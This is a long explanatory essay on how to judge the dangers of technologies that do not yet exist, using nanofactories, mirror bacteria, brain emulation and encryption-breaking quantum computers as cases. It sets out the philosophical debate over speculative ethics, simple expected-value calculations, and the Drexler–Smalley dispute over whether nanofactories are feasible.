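# How to assess the dangers of speculative future technologies from where technology stands today

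## What it means to judge a technology that does not exist yet

Assessing a speculative future technology means trying to judge how dangerous it would be, and what to do about it, before anyone can build it. Scientists and policy analysts have done this for factories that would put nearly every atom of a product in its planned place, bacteria made from mirror-image molecules, computer models that would reproduce a whole brain, and quantum computers large enough to break common encryption. None of these exists, and some may never, so assessors have to reason from what laboratories can do today to what these technologies could do.

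Two of these assessments reached opposite conclusions about whether anyone would see the danger coming. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), by the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, drew on interviews with five people who knew about atom-placing factories and the related science. They thought it extremely unlikely that dangerous capabilities would surprise a close observer of the field, unless someone developed them in secret. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study for the RAND Corporation, found few reliable early warning signs for mirror bacteria.

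Both findings may be right, since they concern different technologies, but they imply different policies. Policymakers can watch and wait if they believe the interviewees, but must act before there is anything to watch if they believe the RAND researchers. Assessors don't know at the outset which of these cases a new technology resembles, so how should they judge a distant danger from where the technology stands now?

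### The vocabulary of risk

A family with a small child is thinking of putting a swimming pool in the garden. Judging the pool's dangers before it exists is much like judging the dangers of a future technology, on a smaller scale.

A *hazard* is anything with the capacity to cause harm. Deep water is a hazard. *Exposure* is contact between the hazard and whoever it could harm: deep water behind a locked fence and deep water beside an open kitchen door are the same hazard with very different exposure. *Probability* is how likely a stated harm is over a stated period, for instance the chance that the child drowns in the pool next summer. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. In the simplest version an analyst multiplies the two for each possible outcome and adds up the results:

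risk = sum over outcomes of (probability × severity)

A grazed knee at the poolside is likely and trivial, a drowning is unlikely and terrible, and the sum takes account of both.

Because the family has not dug the pool, the chance of a drowning contains a factor that would be missing for a pool already in the ground:

P(drowning) = P(pool exists) × P(child reaches the water alone, if it exists) × P(child drowns, if alone in the water)

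Suppose there is a 1 in 2 chance that a family will have a pool by next summer, a 1 in 50 chance that their child then gets to it alone, and a 1 in 20 chance that this ends in a drowning. The probability of a drowning next summer is 1 in 2,000, but it is 1 in 1,000 if the pool exists. Both figures are correct, yet people who argue about future technologies quite often use one kind to rebut the other. For a technology already in use, the first probability is 1, so the two figures are the same. For a speculative technology, the first probability may be the most uncertain number in the calculation. It also depends partly on whether people choose to build the technology, just as the family can decide against a pool.

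Five more terms describe how the garden could come to have a pool. The *end state*, or target, is the mature capability whose danger is in question, here a full pool in the garden. Its description needs to be exact, because "water in the garden" would also cover a birdbath. The *starting point* is whatever people can build or do today that bears on the end state, here a lawn, a spade, a tap and some savings. A *trajectory* is a sequence of developments that could lead from the starting point to the end state, such as digging a hole, lining it and filling it. There is usually more than one trajectory. For example, a family could buy an above-ground pool instead of digging a hole.

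A *milestone* is a recognisable achievement on a trajectory that changes what people can do next. For a family planning a swimming pool, the lined hole is a milestone because anybody with a hose can then fill it with deep water in a day or two. Buying deckchairs shows what the family intends, but it is not a milestone because it doesn't change what anyone can do next. The hose is a *precursor technology*, one that has uses of its own and also brings the end state closer. The family bought it to water their tomatoes, and would think it odd if a neighbour asked them to give it up because of the pool.

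### Four targets

The end state of a speculative technology can be hard to picture. Atomically precise manufacturing (APM), as its main proponent Eric Drexler described it to Open Philanthropy, would use "nanofactories" the size of a desktop machine or larger to guide small molecules mechanically into place and assemble whole objects from a data file. A nanofactory could also make more nanofactories, so the main worry is that a small workshop could produce new weapons cheaply and in bulk. In 2015, researchers could fold DNA into designed shapes and move single atoms across a surface with the tip of a microscope, but nobody was running a focused programme to build a nanofactory, and scientists disagreed about whether one was possible.

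Many biological molecules can take either of two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be a self-replicating organism with these forms reversed. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, reports that laboratories have already made several of the parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and that most experts expect the organism itself to be at least a decade away.

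Whole brain emulation would be a computer model that behaves as a brain does because it reproduces the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a simulation, which only has to match the outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The largest wiring map of a nervous system so far, presented in *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), covers the about 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly. A human brain has 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many.

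A quantum computer could break the widely used RSA-2048 encryption by factoring the numbers, up to 617 digits long, on which it depends. The mathematician Peter Shor designed the algorithm for this in 1994, but nobody has built a machine that can run it on numbers this large. *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days* (Farkas, 2026) describes an estimate by the French company Alice & Bob that just under 23,000 error-resistant quantum bits, or qubits, would be enough. The largest array of qubits, at the California Institute of Technology, has 6,100 and is not a computer capable of this task, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*.

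### Why ordinary risk assessment has little to work with

Someone who inspects a finished pool can look up accident records for similar pools, test whether a child can open the gate, and count how often children come into the garden. Most ordinary risk assessments rely on accident records, tests and exposure data like these. Our family can use such data from other people's pools even before digging. The comparison with mirror bacteria fails here, because none exist yet to learn from.

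Mirror bacteria do not exist yet, so the absence of recorded accidents is not evidence that they would be safe. Records of natural bacteria are a doubtful substitute. At a September 2025 workshop, Nicholas Adams, a co-chair of the planning committee, warned of survivorship bias, because biologists' data describe the organisms that exist now, while the fossil record is full of organisms that failed (National Academies, *Mirror Image Biology*, 2026).

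Testing the components of mirror bacteria can only partly show how dangerous the bacteria would be. Speakers at the workshop suggested exposing animals, or small lab-grown tissues called organoids, to agreed mirror components to see how the immune system responds. These experiments would be worth doing, but they would not show what happens when the mirror material is alive and multiplying. Scientists at the National University of Singapore point out, in The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, that nobody can confirm whether mirror bacteria would outcompete natural ones or cause deadly infections across many species without creating them.

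Exposure data are just as scarce. Participants at the National Academies workshop listed as open questions whether mirror organisms could survive in natural environments, how they would compete for nutrients, and whether predators would attack them. Some asked for a baseline of what now lives in soil, fresh water and the oceans, because without one it would be hard to tell what mirror organisms had changed. One speaker, Karl Thompson, concluded that significant evidence for threat assessments was lacking. This was a personal view and the workshop did not seek a consensus, but the number of open questions supports it.

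Speculative technologies are uncertain in different ways. The harm from the code-breaking computer is fairly clear, because anyone can check the mathematics of Shor's algorithm, and most of the doubt is about when somebody will build the hardware. The doubt about brain emulation is more fundamental. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which biological details a faithful emulation would need, so engineers cannot yet fully specify one, let alone measure its effects.

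Even a well-understood harm may have a cause the assessor did not consider. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December 2026 US security agencies announced that artificial intelligence companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption systems now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and they described the discoveries as adding to the concern about quantum computers. An assessor who judged the threat to encryption only by how far off quantum computers were would have missed this other source of risk.

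Assessors use established scientific principles, calculations, and experiments on components in place of records and tests. The researchers who raised the alarm about mirror life in 2024 built their case largely this way, from existing experiments and known biology. The Singapore scientists share their concern but describe many of the resulting claims as extrapolations, not settled science. That description seems right. An extrapolation from well-tested immunology deserves more weight than a guess and less than an accident record, so assessors must keep track of which claims are of which kind.

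### Two opposite errors

With so little direct evidence, people tend to judge a technology's whole development by either its current state or its imagined final form.

One error is to judge a speculative technology as if it were imminent. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems published a recording of a virtual fruit fly that walks, grooms its head and feeds, and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Journalists began to write about uploading consciousness. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) describes what a fly-brain model of this sort contains. In a 2024 model from Kristin Scott's group at Berkeley, only the wiring and the number of contacts between cells came from the measured map. Software had inferred the chemical type of each connection from images, and the modellers gave every neuron the same firing threshold and timing because nobody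 can measure these cell by cell. The model is real science, since biologists tested its predictions in living flies and confirmed some of them, but it is very far from a human mind.

It is easy to make the same mistake with the "3 days" in headlines about encryption. Three days is how long the proposed machine would need to run, and it doesn't indicate when anyone will build one. Alice & Bob's researchers assumed qubits that avoid one type of error for 100 years, while their best average so far is 44 minutes, according to UA.News.

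Treating a future technology as imminent does harm beyond needless alarm, because precautions against it tend to restrict its precursors too. Singapore scientists want a moratorium on creating mirror organisms, but they warn against applying it to mirror biology in general. They report that more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one mirror-image amino acid.

The opposite error is to judge a future technology only by the harmlessness of today's version. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. A mirror-image drug lasts longer in the body because our enzymes cannot easily break it down and the immune system largely ignores it. In a bacterium, the same property might defeat the immune defences, viruses and predators that hold natural bacteria in check. Unlike a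 drug, a bacterium also reproduces. Decades of good safety data on mirror molecules are therefore very little help in judging how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be.

The newest synthetic cells could mislead in the same way. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported SpudCell, a cell of ordinary handedness assembled from non-living components, which copies its own genome, grows and divides for a few generations. As Science News' *No, SpudCells aren't alive* explains, its makers have to feed it bubbles packed with protein-building machinery and chemically coax it to grow and divide. This dependence is a sound reason to think SpudCell is safe, but it gives no reason to think a later cell that can feed itself would be safe.

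Expertise only partly protects against misjudging a technology that does not exist yet. Several of the scientists who published the 2024 warning about mirror life had regarded a mirror organism as a worthwhile long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a researcher with experience of both laboratory work and biosafety admits to having missed the early warning signs and to speaking out only after others had presented the evidence.

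An assessor can avoid both errors only by working along the trajectory, and the order of the work matters. The assessor first asks whether a remote possibility deserves attention now, when nearer problems compete for the same people and money. If it does, the assessor has to say exactly what the end state is and whether natural law permits it, since nobody can measure the distance to an undefined target. The assessor then measures that distance from today's technology, identifies the milestones in between, and compares the dangers of the individual steps with the danger of the target. Only then can anyone judge whether warning would come in time, a question on which the APM interviewees and the RAND researchers disagreed. The choice of when to act and where to stop depends on the answer, and on how far methods like these can be trusted.

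## Whether remote possibilities deserve attention now

Studying mirror bacteria or nanofactories takes time away from dangers that already exist. Philosophers debated this tradeoff at length in the 2000s with regard to nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Some wrote about mind-reading machines and medicine that would end death, while laboratories were working on antibacterial surfaces and smaller semiconductors.

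### The foreshortened conditional

The philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann thought much of this writing was a mistake. In *If and Then* (2007), he traced the mistake to the way a writer can open a sentence with a possibility ("if people could do this") and end it with a demand on the present ("then we must prepare"), having started to treat the possibility as a fact along the way. He called this foreshortening the conditional.

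One of Nordmann's examples is life extension. Nordmann accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing and become immortal, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounts to murder. This conditional claim creates no obligations today. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that medical research can deliver immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder, so everybody must support the research, however unlikely it is to work. Nordmann does not attribute this extreme version to anyone, and uses it to show where such talk can lead.

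The missing step is a check on whether the "if" can come true. Nordmann contrasts this with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current warming trends continue. People who heard that warning did not start drafting an ethics for life in a drowned country. They asked whether the trend was real and whether anyone could stop it, which are questions about the present and the past. (An if-then commitment, a promise to take a set precaution once a defined capability appears, is a different thing despite the similar name, because it demands nothing until the "if" comes true.)

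### Is the reasoning credulous?

Nordmann's first complaint is that writers of this kind believe too easily. In 2006 a Guardian journalist described a future 30 years away in which brain implants would be routine and life expectancy would be 110. The journalist insisted that this was not far-fetched, since it was the most conservative of several scenarios under debate. Nordmann points out that the journalist had not based this judgement on talking to cognitive scientists or medical researchers.

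A subtler version of this mistake is to confuse what is physically possible, meaning that it breaks no law of nature, with what is technically possible, meaning that humans can make it. A garden swimming pool as deep as a coal mine is physically possible, but no family could dig one. *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about a talk by Nordmann, lists recommendations that follow from this distinction. Nordmann wanted scientists to have the courage to say in public which claims were about physical possibility and which were about technical possibility. He also backed a call for an academy of science to report on whether Drexler's molecular manufacturing was a real possibility.

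Nordmann also objects to shifting the burden of proof. In 2006, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that anyone who pictured the world of 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence was making a big assumption that might well be false, and that it was therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is not a sufficient reason to take it seriously. This is surely right as a rule of inference, since otherwise assessors would have to prepare for everything that nobody has disproved.

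But Bostrom's example, human-level AI before 2050, is no longer the incredible future that Nordmann took it for. In 2026 many people who work on AI expect it far sooner. Someone who had dismissed it in 2007, along with immortality, would have lost years of preparation. Showing that an argument for a possibility is weak doesn't show that the possibility is unlikely, so an assessor still has to judge how likely it is.

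### Scarce concern

Nordmann's second complaint is that ethical concern is scarce, and people who devote it to incredible futures have less of it for developments already under way. In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and Arie Rip, who studies science and technology policy, appealed to their own profession on these grounds. In 2003 three researchers at the University of Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology lagged behind the science. Six years later the field had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip thought that most of this work was too futuristic and that ethicists had created a new gap by getting ahead of the science.

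They wanted more attention to incremental developments. Ethicists were discussing the privacy of thoughts in a world of mind-reading devices, but mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, in which doctors use implants to treat Parkinson's disease. The same technique can alter moods and even personalities. Ethicists had also paid little attention to the remote monitoring of patients, which seemed likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

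In a 2007 book on nanoethics, the editors defended the futuristic work by arguing that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that this ignores the value of whatever else the same people could have done with their time. They also thought that alarm about distant visions can harm ordinary research, which is what the Singapore scientists fear from a badly drawn moratorium on mirror life.

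Nordmann later gave the example of fracking, an old idea that surprised policymakers and technology assessors because they expected the newest science to determine the future energy supply (*Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*).

These are good examples, but they don't show how large the loss was. Nordmann and Rip did not count the hours that went into speculative work, or show that the same people would otherwise have studied deep-brain stimulation. The total amount of attention can also grow. *Responsibility through Anticipation?* (Urueña, 2022) describes how the US National Science Foundation paid for a centre at Arizona State University whose guiding aim was to help society govern nanotechnologies as they emerged. Without the grand promises of nanotechnology, that money might never have gone to ethics.

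Nordmann offered an easy test of which imagined futures deserve attention, which is whether they are already used to justify funded research. Mirror life would arguably have passed well before the 2024 warning, since some researchers already had it as a long-term goal. Nanofactories would probably have failed in 2015, because they had no focused research programme. The test's weakness is that it depends on what funders and researchers intend, so it would miss a danger that arises as a by-product of work with other aims.

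### Are the questions unintelligible?

Nordmann's third and more radical complaint is that some questions about the future make no sense to ask today, even if people have time for them. It is easy to wish to play the piano like Glenn Gould, because everyone knows what lessons and practice do. But asking whether technology could make humanity as a whole better requires a standpoint outside humanity from which to compare the current and changed versions. Nordmann asks whether the world would be better with more people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, and wonders whether they would start fighting each other.

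The later paper on anticipation broadens this argument. Learner drivers can train themselves to expect a child to run after a ball because such things have happened before in the world they know. But Nordmann calls preparing privacy rules for a world of mind-reading machines "an incoherent task", because people who had lived with such machines would have different values, and nobody can know how society would have changed in the meantime. If we judged their technology by our standards, we would be treating them paternalistically.

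Urueña thinks Nordmann's idea of anticipation is too narrow. Nordmann assumes that people imagine futures to learn what may come, but many do it to question the assumptions behind present research. This is a fair defence of those exercises, but it doesn't help an assessor who wants to know how dangerous a technology would be.

For that assessor, much depends on the kind of harm. Whether a mirror bacterium could multiply in a human lung is a question about lungs and immune systems as they are now, and our present values are enough to judge death from infection a harm. The same goes for a quantum computer that exposes bank records. Nordmann could reply that both cases depend on breakthroughs nobody has made. That makes the answers uncertain, but the questions are still meaningful.

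The complaint is stronger against questions about how changed people would live. It is hard to say now whether an emulated mind would regard being switched off and restarted as a kind of death, or what people would want from work if nanofactories brought the global abundance that some writers expect. An assessor can still describe the physical dangers in such cases, but should put little trust in claims about what people would then welcome or regret.

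### Speculation as a red herring

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the issue of speculation is a distraction. If ethicists refused to consider scenarios that seemed too speculative, Roache argued, science would progress without ethical guidance and they would have to give up some of the most important projects in ethics. In Roache's view, it matters less whether a problem is current, or even likely, than whether people are working to maximise what is most valuable. Roache added that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for a highly unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough, so ethicists who considered only "credible" threats would miss such cases.

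This answers the complaint about scarce concern. Roache sets the other two complaints aside in a footnote, saying that they make no compelling case against speculation on their own and that the problem of unintelligibility arguably does not exist. Roache omits the reasons for that last claim for lack of space, so the footnote does not rebut Nordmann's argument about unintelligible questions.

Roache and Nordmann disagree partly over what the word "speculation" covers. Roache counts thought experiments as speculation, and philosophers could hardly work without them. Nordmann does not object to thought experiments, because the people who use them know that the premise is imaginary. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* takes a position closer to Roache's, arguing that speculative thinking lets people raise questions that might otherwise go unasked.

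The two differ less than they seem to, since both want people to spend limited effort where it does the most good. They disagree about where that is. Roache's principle can't settle this disagreement without estimates of how likely and how bad the outcomes are, and for a technology that doesn't exist, those estimates involve a good deal of speculation.

### Exploring without giving orders

Armin Grunwald, who works in technology assessment, the study of what new technologies may do to society, takes a position in between. In *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures*, Grunwald calls the argument about wasted effort misleading, because people act on visions whether or not they are realistic. Germany spent about seven billion marks on a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, inspired by the idea of almost unlimited nuclear energy. The reactor was finished in 1987 but never produced electricity.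 Drexler's idea of building things atom by atom helped to inspire the US government's nanotechnology programme. Grunwald considers that idea refuted, though the scientists whom Open Philanthropy consulted were more divided. A vision that attracts this much money deserves study now, even if nobody ever realises it.

Such study has limited uses. Grunwald accepts speculation about future technologies, but only if somebody works out what kind of knowledge each part rests on. Even then, he sees it as a way to explore and clarify, never as applied ethics, which tells people what to do. An opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School similarly argues that the more someone has to guess about a technology's features, the more theoretical the inquiry should remain. But Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, warn that funders and universities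 may inappropriately restrict speculative bioethics if they judge the whole field by its practical impact.

Grunwald's sorting of knowledge helps separate the different claims within a warning. Suppose someone warns that mirror bacteria could cause a deadly pandemic. The warning contains an established fact, that human enzymes cannot easily break down mirror molecules, and an estimate which that fact supports, that the immune system would respond poorly to a mirror bacterium. It also contains a supposition, that somebody will build one and let it escape, and a value judgement, that preventing this matters more than any medical benefit. A critic who separates these parts can attack the supposition without disputing the biochemistry.

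Grunwald's ban on giving orders seems too strict if it covers every case that contains some speculation. The policy studies on mirror life make recommendations, and much of their content is tested biology. It would be more sensible to give firmer advice when more of the argument rests on established knowledge. Grunwald and Nordmann have since found common ground and co-written a chapter for *Hermeneutics, history, and technology* on studying visions of the future for what they reveal about the people who hold them.

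In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012), the philosopher Philip Brey is more willing to forecast. He divides the work into three levels. At the technology level, an ethicist asks engineers what any version of the technology would involve. At the artifact level, the ethicist asks which devices people are likely to make, and at the application level, how people will use them. The last two levels require existing forecasts and panels of experts, including historians and people who know the market.

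Claims about the technology as a whole are the most reliable. People knew early on that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste, whatever kind of reactor engineers chose. Biologists can already say that any mirror bacterium would consist of molecules that natural enzymes handle badly, but they can only guess whether a company would use one to make medicines. But an assessor can't consider only these general claims. Brey thinks the specific issues raised by nuclear weapons and nuclear energy probably matter more than any fundamental objection to nuclear technology, and admits that forecasts about specific devices and uses often go wrong.

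### What an hour of work changes

A small calculation shows what Nordmann and Roache would have to agree on. All the numbers in it are invented. A researcher has an hour to spend on one of two dangers. The first is a fault in a medical implant that patients already have. The second is a future organism that might kill a billion people. The value of the hour is

deaths averted per hour = probability × deaths if it happens × share of the risk that an hour of work removes

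| | Faulty implant | Future organism |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 200 | 1 billion |
| Expected deaths | 100 | 10,000 |
| Share of the risk an hour removes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected deaths averted per hour | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The organism is a hundred times worse than the implant in expected deaths, but the researcher's hour does ten times more good if spent on the implant, because it is much clearer what to do about a faulty implant than about an organism nobody has made. Anyone who argues from expected deaths alone leaves out how much an hour of work would reduce each danger.

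The result could easily go the other way. If an hour of work removed one millionth of the organism's risk, the two would tie, and any greater effect would favour working on the organism. That could happen, for example, if only a few laboratories could build it and a modest effort persuaded them not to. The number of deaths matters less than people might expect, because even an organism that killed everyone alive would be only about eight times worse than the one in the table. The estimates of the organism's probability and of the effect of an hour's work could each be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so the result depends mainly on them.

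This makes it worth finding out more before choosing. Suppose the figure of 1 in 100,000 reflects ignorance, with a 99 per cent chance that the organism is impossible and a 1 per cent chance that it is possible and carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe. A team with 1,000 hours could put them all into the implant and avert 10 deaths on average. It could also spend the first 10 hours finding out whether the organism is possible. If it is impossible, the other 990 hours go to the implant and avert 9.9 deaths. If it is possible, they go to the organism and avert 99. This averts about 10.8 deaths on average, so the check is worth making even though it will almost certainly show that the organism is impossible. If the check took more than about 80 hours, the team would avert more deaths on average by putting all its time into the implant.

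The calculation assumes that the check gives a reliable answer and that the last hour of work is as useful as the first. But the first hours on a neglected problem are often the most useful, which favours giving a little attention to several remote dangers over giving a lot to one.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

A method seems suspect if it lets a large enough possible loss outweigh any improbability. If a stranger threatens to kill a billion people with a hidden machine unless you hand over your wallet, you can't be certain that the machine doesn't exist. At a probability of one in a million, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, so handing over the wallet seems worthwhile. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. If assessors reasoned this way about technology, whoever described the largest catastrophe could direct everyone's work, and evidence would hardly matter.

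One reply is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. This lets us dismiss the stranger, but it fails when there are many small dangers. If ten thousand separate dangers each have a 1 in 2 million chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 200, yet someone following this rule would ignore them all. Another reply is that the number of people alive limits the possible harm, so nobody can keep raising the stakes for ever. But that limit no longer applies if we also count the future generations that an extinction would prevent.

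A better reply is that the stranger has offered no evidence, and without evidence the machine is just as likely to go off if you do pay. Similarly, a vague fear that a technology will cause a disaster is offset by an equally vague hope that it will prevent one. Evidence of a mechanism breaks this tie. For example, biologists know enough about immunity to have a reason to expect harm from mirror bacteria, and they have no comparable reason to expect mirror bacteria to prevent a disaster. A small probability can go into the calculation if there is a mechanism behind it, but a made-up probability justifies little more than a few hours of looking for a mechanism.

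Many speculative technologies don't raise this problem, because a "remote" technology can be far off without being unlikely. Immortality may be both far off and unlikely. Most experts say that a mirror organism is at least a decade away, but a danger ten years off may still be quite probable. Nordmann's writing about remote possibilities tends to conflate the two meanings.

Nordmann's demand for evidence holds up best against the replies, since even Roache's principle and the invented calculation are useless without a defensible probability. The point about scarce concern also holds up. It is a reason to compare what an hour of work would achieve on each problem, though it doesn't give current problems automatic priority. The argument from unintelligibility holds for questions about the values of people changed by technology, but fails for most questions about physical harm. In the calculation,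 the first few hours were best spent finding out whether the organism was possible, and nobody can find that out about something they haven't defined.

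## Defining the end state and testing whether it is possible

People who disagree about whether a technology is possible often have different technologies in mind. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) use the term atomically precise manufacturing (APM) for drug carriers folded out of DNA and for logic gates that researchers make by rearranging a silicon surface atom by atom, so APM in their sense already exists. Drexler uses the term for a factory that could make almost anything modern industry makes, and scientists still dispute whether such a factory could ever exist.

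### Three versions of one idea

*My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (Snodin, 2022) gives three definitions of APM, each stricter than the last. *Core APM* is a system of atomically precise machines, far too small to see, that mechanically joins small molecules into useful products that are also atomically precise. *Complex APM* also requires that the machinery has many very stiff parts, works in a vacuum at high speed, and feeds a series of larger assembly machines, so that some products can be big enough to hold. *Consequential APM* also requires that the system can make a wide range of high-performance products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, and that each kilogram of machinery makes a kilogram of product within three days.

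The speed and price in the last definition matter most for judging danger. A laboratory that took a year to build a gram of flawless diamond, at the price of a battleship, would have complex APM, but it could not mass-produce weapons.

Snodin calls a technology feasible in principle if a sufficiently advanced civilisation could build it, even if doing so made no economic sense. This test is hard to apply cleanly to consequential APM, whose definition includes a price. If nanofactories worked perfectly but cost too much to maintain, complex APM would be feasible but consequential APM would not.

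### What each kind of argument can prove

The least demanding argument that a technology is feasible is that it would break no known law of nature. This rules out perpetual motion machines, but it doesn't show that anyone could build the technology. A stone arch supports itself once its last stone is in place, but until then it needs a wooden frame underneath. Builders with nothing to hold up the stones might never finish an arch, even though a finished arch breaks no law of nature.

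An existence proof in nature is stronger. Living cells contain ribosomes, molecular machines that join amino acids one at a time into proteins in which every atom has a definite place. As Snodin points out, this means core APM is certainly feasible. But a ribosome consists of flexible molecules, works in water and, in bacteria, adds only about 20 amino acids a second. Nothing in nature assembles diamond gears in a vacuum, so the ribosome does not show that complex APM is feasible. An existence proof only covers things that resemble the example in the relevant respects, and people tend to disagree about which respects are relevant.

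Ordinary bacteria are close to an existence proof for mirror bacteria, because mirror molecules react with one another just as their ordinary counterparts do. A mirror cell would therefore very likely work if someone assembled one and supplied it with mirror food. This does not prove that the cell could live on the ordinary molecules it would find outdoors.

Drexler proposed another approach, *exploratory engineering*, for machines with no natural counterpart. An ordinary engineer designs something in order to make it. An exploratory engineer designs something that nobody can make yet, in order to learn what a future manufacturing process could produce, according to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*. The historian Patrick McCray notes that early space pioneers worked in a similar way (McCray (2013), in *The Once & Future Nano King*). One of them was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher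 who in 1903 published an equation for rocket flight:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass when the fuel is gone)

If a technology looks possible even under pessimistic assumptions, we can be more confident that it is. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 8 kilometres per second, so suppose the rocket needs to supply 10, to allow for gravity and air resistance. Suppose also that its exhaust leaves at only 3 kilometres per second, although hydrogen burning in oxygen can exceed 4. A single rocket would then have to weigh 28 times as much full as empty, which looks nearly impossible to build. If two rockets are stacked and each supplies half the speed, the ratio for each falls to about 5. An ordinary steel drum of oil weighs roughly ten times as much full as empty, so a ratio of 5 leaves room for an engine and some cargo.

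A design that works on pessimistic assumptions sets a lower bound, since people with better tools should be able to do at least as well. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) describes the method this way. However, the rocket calculation leaves out the fuel pumps, the steering and the engine cooling, and relies on engineers finding a way to provide them. Engineers did so for rockets, but a generous margin on exhaust speed would not have helped if one of the missing parts had been impossible. Exploratory engineering in general has the same weakness.

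### The dispute over nanofactories

Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) applied this method to APM. According to Open Philanthropy, he calculated that the machinery could assemble a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds (under three hours), and that a set of factories could double itself in the same time. He also calculated that computers built this way could carry out 10 million billion instructions per second per watt. Snodin deliberately chose a less demanding threshold of three days per kilogram.

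In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler describes a conveyor that carries molecular parts at 10 centimetres per second, spaced one nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) apart. Ten centimetres is 100 million nanometres, so a device beside the conveyor could perform about 100 million reactions a second, roughly five million times the rate of a bacterial ribosome.

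Heat is an obvious threat to such a machine, because it makes every part shake. Drexler gave a whole chapter of *Nanosystems* to the problem. In the simplest case, the physics comes down to one line:

typical wobble = √(k × T ÷ stiffness)

Here T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, the tip of an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart, so the arm will usually hit the right one. An arm 100 times less stiff would wobble by 0.2 nanometres and would often miss. Drexler's mature factory therefore needs hard, stiff parts. He accepts that a machine made of soft biological molecules could not position small molecules so accurately.

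Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, wrote in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). He argued that a machine for handling single atoms would need fingers. Because these would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too thick to fit around the site of a reaction, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. In an exchange that Chemical & Engineering News published in 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that enzymes and ribosomes work without them. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that living things cannot make steel or crystals of silicon.

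Drexler and Smalley were partly arguing about different machines. Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) used the phrase "universal assembler" in a heading, though it acknowledged that assemblers could not build everything. In the 2015 conversation, Drexler said that Smalley had attacked an impossibly versatile device that is not part of APM, and that *Nanosystems* met a stricter standard of proof than the earlier book. His complaint is fair, but the ribosome was a poor answer to a question about hard materials, because it proves only that core APM is feasible. No one Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that the exchange had settled the matter.

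In a 2004 report, Britain's Royal Society said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy found that only two pages of the report dealt with the subject. Those pages cited the correspondence between Drexler and Smalley, one paper Drexler had co-written, and a Harvard chemist's opinion, and they seemed to be about an assembler that could make any object. The lack of published evidence was a good reason not to expect nanofactories soon, but it is weak evidence about what a far more advanced civilisation could build.

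In 2006, at the request of the US Congress, a committee of the National Academies examined the question in a little more depth, over four pages. It identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but declined to rely on them, concluding that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rates or energy efficiency that such systems would eventually reach. Part of the difficulty was that scientists usually test ideas by experiment and engineers usually design things they can build almost immediately, whereas Drexler had done neither. The committee recommended funding experiments that would connect with the theory. Its finding about performance counts more heavily against consequential APM, which has to meet targets for speed and cost, than against complex APM.

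Richard Jones, a physicist who read Drexler's *Nanosystems* closely, made the most useful criticism of it. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* (2004), he found that the book was carefully written and that its proposals did not obviously break any physical law. But he thought many vital components remained "black boxes", with a stated function but no worked-out mechanism. He also thought Drexler's supporters seriously underestimated the strong forces between surfaces at the nanoscale and the constant jostling caused by heat.

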